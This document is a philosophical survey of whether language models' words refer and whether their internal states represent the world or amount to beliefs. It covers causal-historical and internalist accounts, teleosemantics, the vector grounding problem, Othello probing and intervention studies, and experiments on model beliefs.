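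They give several reasons why a language model doesn't have even implicit attitudes of this kind:

- Before a model processes text, software cuts it into pieces called tokens, which often don't match words, and replaces each piece with a number. The number for "bat" is the same for the animal and the cricket bat.
- Engineers use the same kind of network for proteins and brain scans, and nothing in the numbers tells it that its data are language.
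- Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has any beliefs, they are about tokens.

The point about "bat" is true only of the first stage of processing. A transformer then adjusts its representation of each token based on the surrounding tokens. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT, an early language model, in which the representations of an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for its different senses. So the model does carry information about which sense the word has in a given context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the clusters are also open to many interpretations. This raises the question of whether a model's internal states represent anything, which the next section discusses.

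Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider the proposal that a model's output gets its meaning somewhat as a photocopy does. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defend a version of it, on which training makes models sensitive to whether text is intelligible. In reply, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but entirely different meanings. If its members happened to write the same strings we do, a model trained on their texts would have the same settings and output as one trained on ours. They conclude that models are sensitive to patterns in text, not to its meaning.

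This may be a good reply to Lederman and Mahowald, but an externalist can accept all of it. Someone on Twin Earth learns "water" the same way someone here does, makes the same sounds and has the same beliefs about the liquid, but the word still refers to something else. Two models with the same settings could also produce the same words with different references if the words came from different communities.

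Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people can learn so much from a model's output even if it is meaningless. They say readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, will assume that "bat" means the animal, because only then would the answer be relevant and informative. On this account, the sentence about Ida Corran isn't true, but a reader who treats it as if a person had written it will form a true belief about her.

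That is a coherent explanation of what the reader does, but it doesn't explain why the pretence works so well. The reader ends up with a true belief about Corran because somebody wrote about her, the model learned from that writing, and its output matched her name with the right lighthouse. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this history and deny that it amounts to reference. But the history still explains why the sentence informs readers about one woman's life and not another's, which is most of what people want reference to explain.

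### The objection that people refer and words don't

Externalists look for a word's meaning in its connections with the world, while internalists look for it in the minds of those who use it. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, write as internalists. They accept that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument holds for a narrow class of words such as names, but deny that it extends much further. They argue that the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts and not to an object somebody once pointed at. "Here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind, and a language model has no obvious location. The histories of ordinary words may also get lost in processing, since one widely used system splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody has ever used "lessness" to refer to anything.

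The limit on scope is fair, because even if "Ida Corran" refers to Corran, that doesn't explain how "kept" and "for" contribute to a true sentence about her. The point about tokens is weaker. A printed name has a history of referring to someone, even though the printer builds it out of dots that have no such history.

Baggio and Murphy then object to the idea that words refer at all. They agree with P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1950 that only people refer. A reader would see the same marks in Luke's text message and in a trail of ants that happened to spell the same sentence. Baggio and Murphy think the difference is that the reader suspects that Luke meant something. But if the phone had garbled an advertisement into that sentence, the reader would be wrong, and nobody would have referred to Peano. So they need Luke's intention as well as the reader's opinion of it, and they again disagree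 with Mandelkern and Linzen about whether anything else could take the place of an intention.

Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with denying reference altogether. If a model writes a partly wrong biography of Peano, people need to be able to say which parts are false. But if "Peano" in the biography refers to nobody, its sentences are false only under the interpretations that readers bring to them. Baggio and Murphy therefore suggest that the characters a model plays, such as a helpful assistant, might count as members of our speech community even if the model doesn't. A character in a novel can refer to Napoleon, but the novelist supplies the intention, and it isn't clear who would supply it for the assistant.

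### Meaning from grammar or from design

Green thinks there is an easier way to show that a model's words have their usual meaning. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a particular language, with its grammar, whether or not the speaker understands them. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence made up of a noun and a verb. The words would still mean that the dog barks, and they could be true or false, even though he didn't understand them. But he would not have said that the dog barks, because on his account that requires understanding the words. If dust settled on a table in the shape of those words, the marks would not be a sentence, because grammar had no part in producing them. Grammar plainly affects what language models produce, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep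 their ordinary meanings.

This covers "for" and "kept" as well as names, and it doesn't require an intention to refer. Green accepts that some output will be ambiguous. A model trained on text about both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis may produce an "Aristotle" that refers to neither in particular. He says this happens to human speakers too.

But grammar can't give the words their meanings, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary community uses the grammar of English and its words mean different things. Green's sentence is about dogs because he got it from people who speak Swahili. His argument therefore relies on a history of use, as Koch's does, although it makes fewer claims about how that history works.

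*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a chatbot's sentences can be true because of what its designers intended. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it has no intentions, because somebody designed it to show the temperature. Similarly, a chatbot's designers meant it to give true answers to questions, so when it answers correctly, its sentences are true.

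But the designers have probably never heard of Ida Corran, and their general wish for true answers can't pick her out, so something else has to connect the name with her. According to the essay, a model treats a name as a detailed description of its bearer. That brings back Luke's problem. If most of what a model had read about Peano was really true of Gödel, the description would fit Gödel, and "Peano" in the model's output would refer to him instead of Peano. The designers' intentions may explain why a false answer counts as a failure of the system, but they don't explain whom the answer is about.

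### The invented keeper

"Osric Pellam" is a harder test, because the model produced it as fluently as it produced Corran's name. Applied to the two names, the accounts give these results:

| Account | "Ida Corran" | "Osric Pellam" |
|---|---|---|
| Koch: training continues the chain | Refers to Corran | Refers to nobody, because no chain leads back to a bearer |
| Cappelen and Dever: main source of information | Refers to Corran | Refers to nobody, unless one person is the source of what the model connects with the name |
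| Ostertag: history alone is not enough | Refers only if the model has the right intentions or doesn't need them | Has no earlier reference to preserve |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye: no intentions, no meaning | Means nothing, but readers can lend it a reference to Corran | Means nothing, and readers who look for a bearer find none |
| Baggio and Murphy: people refer | Doesn't refer, but readers can use it to think about Corran | Doesn't refer, though readers may imagine a man |
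| Green: grammar preserves ordinary meaning | Has its usual reference | Is grammatically a name, but has no usual reference |
| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*: designers' intentions | Refers, because the system works as intended | Shows that the system has failed |

The causal accounts explain the difference best. The model produced both names by the same process, but only one of them came from people writing about its bearer. Even if a dentist in Ohio were called Osric Pellam, the sentence wouldn't be about him, because he had nothing to do with producing it.

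John Hale complicates matters, because he really was the next keeper. Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a new name by giving a description, and that users could then pick it up. If local people read the model's answer and began to use "Osric Pellam" for whoever took over from Corran, the name might come to refer to Hale. It is less clear that the name referred to him when the model first wrote it. A museum guide who has read a good deal about Hale but gets his name wrong might write "Her successor was Osric Pellam" and mean Hale. A bored pupil might write the same sentence to fill a gap in a worksheet, picking any name and meaning nobody.

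The words are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the model is more like the guide or the pupil. It would look more like the guide if it had learned from a page about Hale and then reported his injury in the storm of 1893 under the wrong name, and more like the pupil if it knew nothing about any later keeper. Even if it resembled the guide, that wouldn't prove it meant Hale, because it might have mixed up a name and a story without meaning anyone by either.

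### What the reply changes in Smith's argument

The externalists support Smith on one point, his claim that reference is not effective. He meant that reference needn't make any causal difference to a mechanism here and now. Twin Earth is an example, because "water" can refer to different things for two speakers who grasp the word in the same way.

They also limit what Smith's USB stick example can prove. Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel, but "Peano" in his message still refers to Peano. So a machine's inability to tell one stick from another doesn't show that its words refer to neither. Smith could accept this, because he agreed that computers have real semantic relations with the world, and reference inherited from human writers could be one of them.

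Mandelkern and Linzen don't address Smith's claim about systems, because they set aside whether a model itself refers. Koch does too, although he has some sympathy for the idea that a model always refers to whatever its words refer to. On that idea, saying that a model refers would tell us nothing beyond what we already knew about its words. By contrast, the nurse who misread a wristband said "patient 12" but meant the man in the next bed, which was possible because she had someone in mind apart from the words.

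Here too, one kind of deference can occur without the other. A model can inherit Ida Corran's name by deferring to other speakers, or through whatever takes the place of deference in a machine. Suppose someone finds the lighthouse logbook, which shows that Corran left in 1887, after sixteen years. The sentence about eighteen years is false of her, whether or not the model ever changes it. Smith's question was whether the model would treat the logbook as a reason to think it had been wrong about Corran, and that can't be settled from the history of her name.

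## Whether the internal states of AI systems represent the world

Before a language model writes "Ida Corran kept the light for eighteen years", it computes many vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The history of Corran's name may explain why the printed words are about her, but nobody has used those vectors to name anyone. If one of them is about Corran, something other than a chain of speakers must make it so. Brains raise the same problem, because nobody reads a nurse's neurons to find out whom she is thinking of. Philosophers have therefore looked for relations that don't already involve meaning and could make an internal state about something without an interpreter.

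### Information and error

Fred Dretske started from information. According to his *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a state S carries the information that something is F only if

P(F | S) = 1

In other words, once S has occurred, it is certain that the thing is F. In this sense, a thermometer in an empty room carries information about the room's temperature even if nobody reads it.

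Under this definition, a state can't misrepresent the world. Suppose the sensor on Ana Reyes's arm puts the hospital's program into an alarm state when she has a fever, but also when she is lying on a hot-water bottle. The alarm doesn't make a fever certain, so it carries only the information that she has a fever or is lying on a hot-water bottle, which is true whenever the alarm occurs. Lowering the required probability to 0.95 doesn't help, because although she would usually have a fever when the alarm occurred, nothing would make the alarm wrong when she didn't.

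In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguished what a state indicates from what it has the function of indicating. Suppose a young jay eats a butterfly with orange and black wings and gets sick. From then on, the internal state that such butterflies produce in the jay makes it turn away. The state came to control the jay's behaviour because it indicated poison, so indicating poison is now its function. If a harmless butterfly with the same markings produces the state, the jay misrepresents the butterfly as poisonous. The state got its function from the jay's own learning, not from an interpreter or designer.

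### What a state was selected for

Ruth Millikan's theory, which she set out briefly in "Biosemantics" (1989), explains a state's content by what natural selection or learning shaped it to do. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. A slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because beavers dive at slaps today as a result of past occasions when the danger was real and diving saved them. On this view a state can be wrong most of the time, which would be impossible if content depended on correlation alone.

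Dretske and Millikan disagreed about whether certain bacteria can misrepresent anything. Oxygen harms these bacteria, and they contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field points downwards as well as north, so the bacteria swim down towards mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water, they may swim up and die. Dretske doubted that such simple creatures clearly misrepresent anything, since their magnets still point along the local field. Millikan thought they do, because earlier bacteria survived by reaching water with little oxygen, and the direction of the field mattered only as a way of getting there.

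### Whether training can take the place of natural selection

A neural network learns by many small adjustments to its weights. In the basic method, a computer works out how the network's error would change if each weight increased slightly, and then moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × rate at which the error rises with the weight

Unlike evolution, training involves no births or deaths, but the jay's learning didn't either. In all three cases, a state has its present influence because of what it did earlier. If that is what gives a state a function, training can give functions to a network's states.

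The philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that poses a problem for any such theory, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact double of a man. Suppose someone similarly filled a network with random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained model. The network would answer every question as the model does, but according to the theory its states would represent nothing, because nothing had selected them. Many people find this hard to believe. A defender can reply that content is supposed to explain why a state is there, and that in the chance double there is nothing to explain. In any case, nobody has obtained a working language model by chance, so the example counts against the theory more than against the claim that actual models represent things.

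It is harder to say which facts about the world a language model's internal states were selected to track during training, because the model is first trained only to predict the next piece of text.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

According to conceptual role theories, a state's meaning lies in its relations to other states. Someone who has the concept "and", for example, is ready to infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet". Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use this idea to dispute Bender and Koller's octopus example. They argue that the example wrongly assumes that reference determines meaning, since "unicorn" and "dragon" both refer to nothing but mean different things. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds, in describing their view, that people don't ground "justice", "prime number" or "quark" directly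 in perception either, and that a learner can pick up the relations between such concepts from text.

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They also hold that nobody can tell what a model's states mean from its architecture, training data or objective, and that one has to examine how the states relate to one another. Millikan would say almost the opposite, since she thinks a state's meaning depends on its history. If a system identical to a trained model came about by chance, its states would mean nothing on Millikan's theory, but they would mean the same as the model's on a conceptual role theory like Piantadosi and Hill's. On that kind of theory, training matters only because it produces the right relations, and any other process that produced them would do as well.

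The theory has most trouble explaining misrepresentation. It can explain why someone who calls a married man a bachelor has misused a concept. But "eighteen years" may fit with everything else a model connects with Corran, and someone would have to check the lighthouse logbook to find that the figure is wrong. The second hospital's identical program raises the same problem, because its "patient 12" is somebody else. The philosopher Ned Block, an early defender of conceptual roles, accepted that a complete theory needs a second factor to connect concepts with things. If Piantadosi and Hill accept this too, their account explains how a model could draw the right inferences about lighthouse keepers, but not how it could be right or wrong about Corran.

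In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) denies that handling symbols is completely separate from having meanings. Even a machine that only manipulates symbols has to identify each one and its position among the others, and he counts this as "minimal semantic contents". But such contents are at most about symbols. A program can identify the string "patient 12" every time it occurs without having any state that is about the patient.

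Researchers who build language systems disagree about this as much as philosophers do. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 poll in which about half of the researchers polled agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether Harnad's worry about symbols that are explained only by other symbols also applies to networks that compute with vectors. A vector is less arbitrary than the shape of the word "horse", because words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that are close together. But closeness is a relation between vectors, so it doesn't by itself connect the vector for "horse" to horses.

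Researchers use "grounding" in at least five senses, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | A state and the dogs it is about |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations | The concept "dog" and a stored image of a dog |
| Relational | One representation and others | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
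| Communicative | What two speakers mean | Two people make sure they mean the same animal |
| Epistemic | A representation and a store of knowledge | "Dog" and a database entry about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. A stored image or a database entry is another representation, so something still has to make it about dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

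To show that sensory detail is not enough, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained to predict what comes next in recordings of everything people see, hear and do over a lifetime. Its representation of the word "dog" would be richly connected with barking, fur and the movements of throwing a stick. But like a language model, it would have learned only from records of other people's dealings with the world. The recordings contain more information about dogs than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this a difference of degree.

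The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding, which combine information with selection:

1. The state stands in an appropriate causal and informational relation to something in the world.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Text can satisfy the first condition because the people who write it deal with the world. Even word order carries information, as in "veni, vidi, vici", where Caesar's verbs follow the order of the events. The connection to the world is indirect, as it is for names that people learn from other speakers.

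For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People who have been told to prefer truthful answers rank several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. Internal states that help produce true answers therefore persist because they carry information about the world. If such a state later leads to a false answer, it has failed at its function and is a misrepresentation. The model's states are still about the world even if it makes many such mistakes, just as the beavers' false alarms are still about danger.

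One objection is that people reward what they believe. If the history website says that Corran served eighteen years, someone who checks it will approve that figure, even though she served sixteen. Perhaps the state behind the answer only has the function of tracking what people will approve. One possible answer draws on the magnetic bacteria. Their magnets helped them survive by pointing to water with little oxygen, so Millikan says the magnets represent such water and not survival. Similarly, a state in a language model persists by winning approval, but what it represents depends on how it won that approval. If people checked the facts, the state won approval by carrying information about lighthouse keepers, but if they approved whatever sounded confident, it only tracks what sounds confident. So the argument works best where people can check the answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit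 it to subjects where the training emphasised accuracy. It also applies when a computer runs the model's code and rewards the model if the code works, because the reward then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that, in some domains, training a network to predict text may be enough for its internal states to represent the world. People can report in thousands of ways that Reyes has a fever. A network that tracked the fever could predict the next word in many of these reports more efficiently than one that memorised them all.

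Harnad disagreed in a reply on his blog, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), where he argued that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down". He and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 grounded words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, but a learner has to connect those 1,000 with the world directly, by being able to recognise and handle what they stand for. Blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they already have words grounded in their own experience, whereas a model that has only text has no grounded words to start from.

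This is a good objection to the claim that such a model understands its words. Harnad wants the words to mean something to the model, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models know what they mean. If a history outside the model can give its states their content, the people who ate apples and wrote about them can provide the direct connection with apples.

### Finding a board inside a network

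The arguments so far are about what training could produce. Some of the clearest evidence of what it does produce comes from the board game Othello, in which each move places a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs and changes their colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. The network was not given the rules or told that there was a board, but it learned to make legal moves almost every time. It could have done this by learning which moves tend to follow which, or by keeping track of the discs.

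The researchers used probes, which are small programs that learn to predict something from the numbers inside a network, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. Their best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares. Probes of an untrained network with random weights were wrong about 26.2%, so most of the information the probes found came from training.

These probes could do a fair amount of calculation themselves, so perhaps they were working out the board from information that the network never put together. A linear probe can do much less. It multiplies each number in the network's vector by a fixed weight and adds the results:

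score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *h*s are the numbers in the network, and the *w*s and *b* are what the probe has learned. Linear probes did poorly in the first study because they looked for the researchers' own categories, and the network had learned different ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network, which predicts moves for both players in turn, encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for those categories worked.

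A successful probe shows only a correlation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the experiment through a story about a bird that overhears a game of Othello and calls out moves, nearly all of them legal. The players then find two kinds of seeds on the ground, arranged in a grid that matches the board. The bird might still choose its calls without using the seeds. To find out, the players could change one seed. If the next call is legal on the altered grid but not on the real board, the bird is using the seeds.

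The researchers did the same to the network, changing its internal numbers so that a probe would read one square as having the other colour, and then checked which moves it predicted. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions had an average of about 2.7 errors without the change and about 0.1 with it. Some of the altered boards can't arise in any legal game, so the network couldn't have learned what to do from similar games. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that in the later experiments, adding to the vector in the direction that a linear probe had found was enough to change the network's moves.

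The difference between a probe and an intervention is important because a probe can succeed easily. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board even from a network with one layer instead of eight. A single layer has hardly any room to work through a game's captures one after another, so an accurate reading may not show that a network follows the game as a player would. But the result extends beyond one kind of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and found that all of them recovered the layout of the board, and that their internal features could be matched to it without labelled examples with up to 99% accuracy.

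Othello is still an unusual case. A computer generated many of the games by choosing legal moves at random, so those games had no physical discs for the network's states to be about. The experiments show that a network can recover and use a hidden structure behind its data, but not that it has a state about a particular object that exists independently of the data.

### Places, dates and directions

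Place names are closer to the subject of the dispute. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study that used probes on several language models to predict the coordinates of cities and countries, and whether two countries share a border. All the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes on the Llama 2 models and could estimate the latitude and longitude of places and the years in which historical figures died.

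A model may contain a map that has no effect on what the model writes, so here too, changing the internal state and observing the output gives better evidence than finding the map. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features that stood for Texas and replaced them with the features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The Texas features did what a representation of Texas would do, linking Dallas to its state and the state to its capital.

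However, a map's structure alone can't determine which part of the world it represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière report a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who drew small worlds out of text characters and gave the model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words. GPT-3 could then use other direction words correctly, even when the experimenters had rotated the whole world. This is good evidence that it had learned how the directions relate to one another. But the same relations hold in a world where north is on the left, so they don't determine which way north is. The examples had to determine that, just as the history of place names would have to determine which places they refer to in ordinary text.

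### Accurate predictions from the wrong law

A network can also predict well without recovering the structure behind its data. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a network on the paths of planets until it predicted them accurately. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law, according to which two bodies attract each other with a force

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

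where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They gave the network a small amount of information about forces and looked at how it extended this to new cases. If it had been relying on Newton's law, its predictions should have followed the law. They didn't, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the predicted forces, they got a nonsensical one.

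They ran a similar test with Othello and found that networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the results of the earlier interventions, because a network may use an internal board to choose its moves but keep only as much of it as that choice requires.

The planetary result is compatible with the network's states being about planets. Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of Mars's orbit decades before Newton published his law, and he was thinking about Mars even though his ideas about forces were wrong. Training selected the network's states for predicting positions, so a teleosemantic theorist should expect them to track positions and not forces. But the result does count against inferring from accurate predictions that a network has found the causes behind its data. This weakens the tentative argument from text prediction, because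 a network may learn a patchwork of rules that works well enough even where tracking the causes would be more efficient.

### What cameras, tools and bodies add

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a camera and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions, and a separate controller carries them out. The language model learns nothing from the robot's successes and failures, so connecting it to the robot doesn't change the content of its states. By contrast, developers trained the model RT-2 to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. That training could select states because they carry information about, say, where a cup is.

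They also doubt that the states of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, represent the world, because they think nothing in its training gave those states the function of tracking it. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello. If training a model to predict moves can select for states that track a board, training one to match photographs with captions should be able to select for states that track whether a photograph contains a dog.

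Robots have moved in the direction that Coelho Mollo and Millière's account favours since they wrote the first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*. In a blog post about the paper, they point to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from images, language, and the robot's joint positions and actions together. At least some of the models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. If a robot misjudges where a cup is, it fails to grasp the cup, whatever anyone thinks of its answer.

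Cameras and tools also provide current information about particular things. A model's training ended before anyone recorded Reyes's temperature for this afternoon, so no state the model acquired from its training text could carry that information. An AI agent that queries the hospital's sensor receives a number that depends on her current temperature. If the agent can also read her wristband through a camera, it can check whether the sensor is on the right patient.

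It is less clear what represents the world in such an agent. Suppose it writes "Reyes: 39" in a file, and later reads the file and calls a nurse. The content might belong to the language model, to the file or to the whole system over time. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave this question open but suggest that different components may get their content from different histories. They also take seriously the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. "Mine" and "yours" were easy to recognise once someone had thought of them, but a robot might track some feature of cups that matters for gripping and has no name in any language. Its states would then represent something in the world, though not cups as we understand them.

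### What Smith could accept

Smith could accept most of this, since he thought the weights of a neural network might well represent relations to distant things. His super-sunflower roughly meets both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, because the direction it faces carries information about the hidden sun, and facing the sun gives the plant an advantage.

Representation of this kind doesn't require much. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, observes that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, such as oven thermostats, until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Kryszak means this as an objection, but a teleosemantic theorist can accept that an oven thermostat has a state that represents the oven's temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly point out that certain neurons represent edges in what an animal sees without knowing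 anything about edges.

Smith denied that present systems hold such states answerable to the things they are about. The Othello network is a simple example. After the researchers change its internal board, the moves it received still imply the real board, so it has evidence that the internal one is wrong. But its next move fits the altered board. If someone altered a nurse's memory so that she believed Reyes had no fever, she would probably act on the false memory too. But when she read 39 on the chart, she could ask which was wrong and take Reyes's temperature again.

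## What follows for the beliefs and understanding of AI systems

The nurse with the altered memory would have a false belief about Ana Reyes. The Othello network also acts on an altered internal board, but few people would say it believes that a disc is black. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state or a pattern of behaviour a belief. One view is that a system must be able to refer before it can believe anything.

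### The argument from reference to belief

The argument can take this form:

1. Every belief is about something.
2. A system's states are about something only if the system can refer.
3. Present AI systems cannot refer.
4. So present AI systems believe nothing.

The second step treats reference and intentionality as the same thing, but a child can believe that Father Christmas is coming tonight even though there is no such person for her to refer to. One could reply that she can think about him only because she can refer to other things, such as chimneys and presents. That is plausible, but the argument then applies only to a system that refers to nothing at all, and it is hard to show that any current language model is one.

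The argument also relies on two senses of "refer". If referring means having an internal state that tracks something in the world, the second step is reasonable, but the third is probably false, because training seems to give networks such states. If referring means taking an object as an object, in Smith's demanding sense, the third step may be true, but the second would imply that toddlers have no beliefs, and a toddler plainly believes that her grandmother is in the kitchen.

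Some definitions of belief are easy to satisfy. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of a state to be achieved, and concludes that there are good reasons to ascribe both to many AI systems. By these definitions, a thermostat might also believe that the room is at 18 degrees and want it to be at 20, so anyone who finds that absurd has to explain what else belief requires.

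### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Daniel Dennett answered that a believer is anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as one. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. We take the physical stance when we work from the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. A player who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, though nobody can predict its next move by tracing its electrical currents.

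Dennett thought such beliefs were more than fictions, because the intentional stance lets us see real patterns that someone who knew only the physics would miss. We can take the same stance towards a thermostat, but we gain almost nothing by it, because we can already predict what it will do from its design. He accepted that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people.

On this view, an interpreter works out a system's beliefs and their objects together, partly from the system's surroundings, and doesn't need to establish what the system refers to first. Little about the mechanism in a thermostat ties its states to room temperature, since with a different sensor and switch it could control the water level in a tank. Dennett observed that such substitutions become harder as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting. An AI agent that reads wristbands, queries sensors and calls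 nurses would be much harder to interpret as dealing with anything but patients.

Similarly, dispositional accounts hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason as if it were true. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires on such accounts. The paper reaches the same conclusion on Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are internal representations with the right causal role. It makes an exception for psychofunctionalism, the view that the science of the human mind must discover what that role is. Language agents work so differently from human minds internally that a psychofunctionalist may deny that they have beliefs.

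Dispositional accounts are hard to apply when a system's words and actions conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that what models write sometimes doesn't match what they do as agents, and calls this the "knowing-doing gap". Suppose an agent tells a user that a backup is out of date and then restores her files from it. It has some of the dispositions of a system that believes the backup is out of date, but lacks an important one, the disposition to avoid relying on it. People are inconsistent too, like the passenger who insists that flying is safe while gripping the armrest. But if a system's words and actions conflicted most of the time, ascribing beliefs to it would no longer help anyone predict what it would do.

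### Testing whether one belief explains many answers

Experiments can investigate whether models are consistent enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from interpretationism, the general form of Dennett's view. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

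They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely something was, such as that a certain player was the werewolf, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on it. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case by a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For each decision they assumed that

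log odds of saying yes = *α* + *β* × log odds of *z*

The log odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The constants *α* and *β* depend on the question, and *β* is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely.

Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

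They also put the same decision in different ways. Suppose a bet wins 9 points if a patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth taking when

9 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 10%. A model that acts on a single belief should therefore take the bet in the same cases in which it says yes when told to do so above 10%. Weaker models often needed a higher probability when the decision looked like a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

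It is less clear whose belief *z* is. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked each for a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So a belief may belong to one conversation, and the same model may form a different belief in another.

These results are good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs in the interpretationist's sense, at least about questions with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that models believe anything. The results also do not address Smith's example of the swapped stick. A model that reads a patient's age and test results would presumably give the same answer about anyone with those figures, so its belief may be about whoever fits the record. It can still be a belief, just as the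 hospital manager can believe that the tallest patient needs a longer bed without having met him.

### From correct answers to a mind

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose externalism about AI outputs came up earlier, now defend a much stronger claim. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents that can know, believe and want things. The part of their argument that concerns belief is short:

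1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Asked for the capital of France, it gives the correct answer, Paris.
2. If something can be relied on to give correct answers to many different questions about a subject, it has knowledge of that subject.
3. Anything that knows something believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

They reach goals in a similar way, since answering is an action, actions require intentions, and intentions bring goals with them.

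Cappelen and Dever treat correct answers as evidence of belief, just as a teacher treats exam answers as evidence of what a pupil knows, but they do not claim that belief consists in behaviour. Someone who agrees that a model has answered correctly but denies that it knows the answer needs a reason for treating the pupil differently. They also deny that a model's mistakes show it has no mind, because children make things up and give irrelevant answers too.

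The weak point in Cappelen and Dever's argument is the step from answering questions to knowing the answers. A railway company's enquiry program can correctly answer many different questions about trains, but few people think it knows when the next one leaves. They could reply that their steps allow exceptions and that the program is one because it works so simply. But a sceptic can then ask whether the way a language model works makes it an exception too. Cappelen and Dever's argument means that the sceptic has to explain why it would, which is an advance, but it doesn't rule out a successful explanation.

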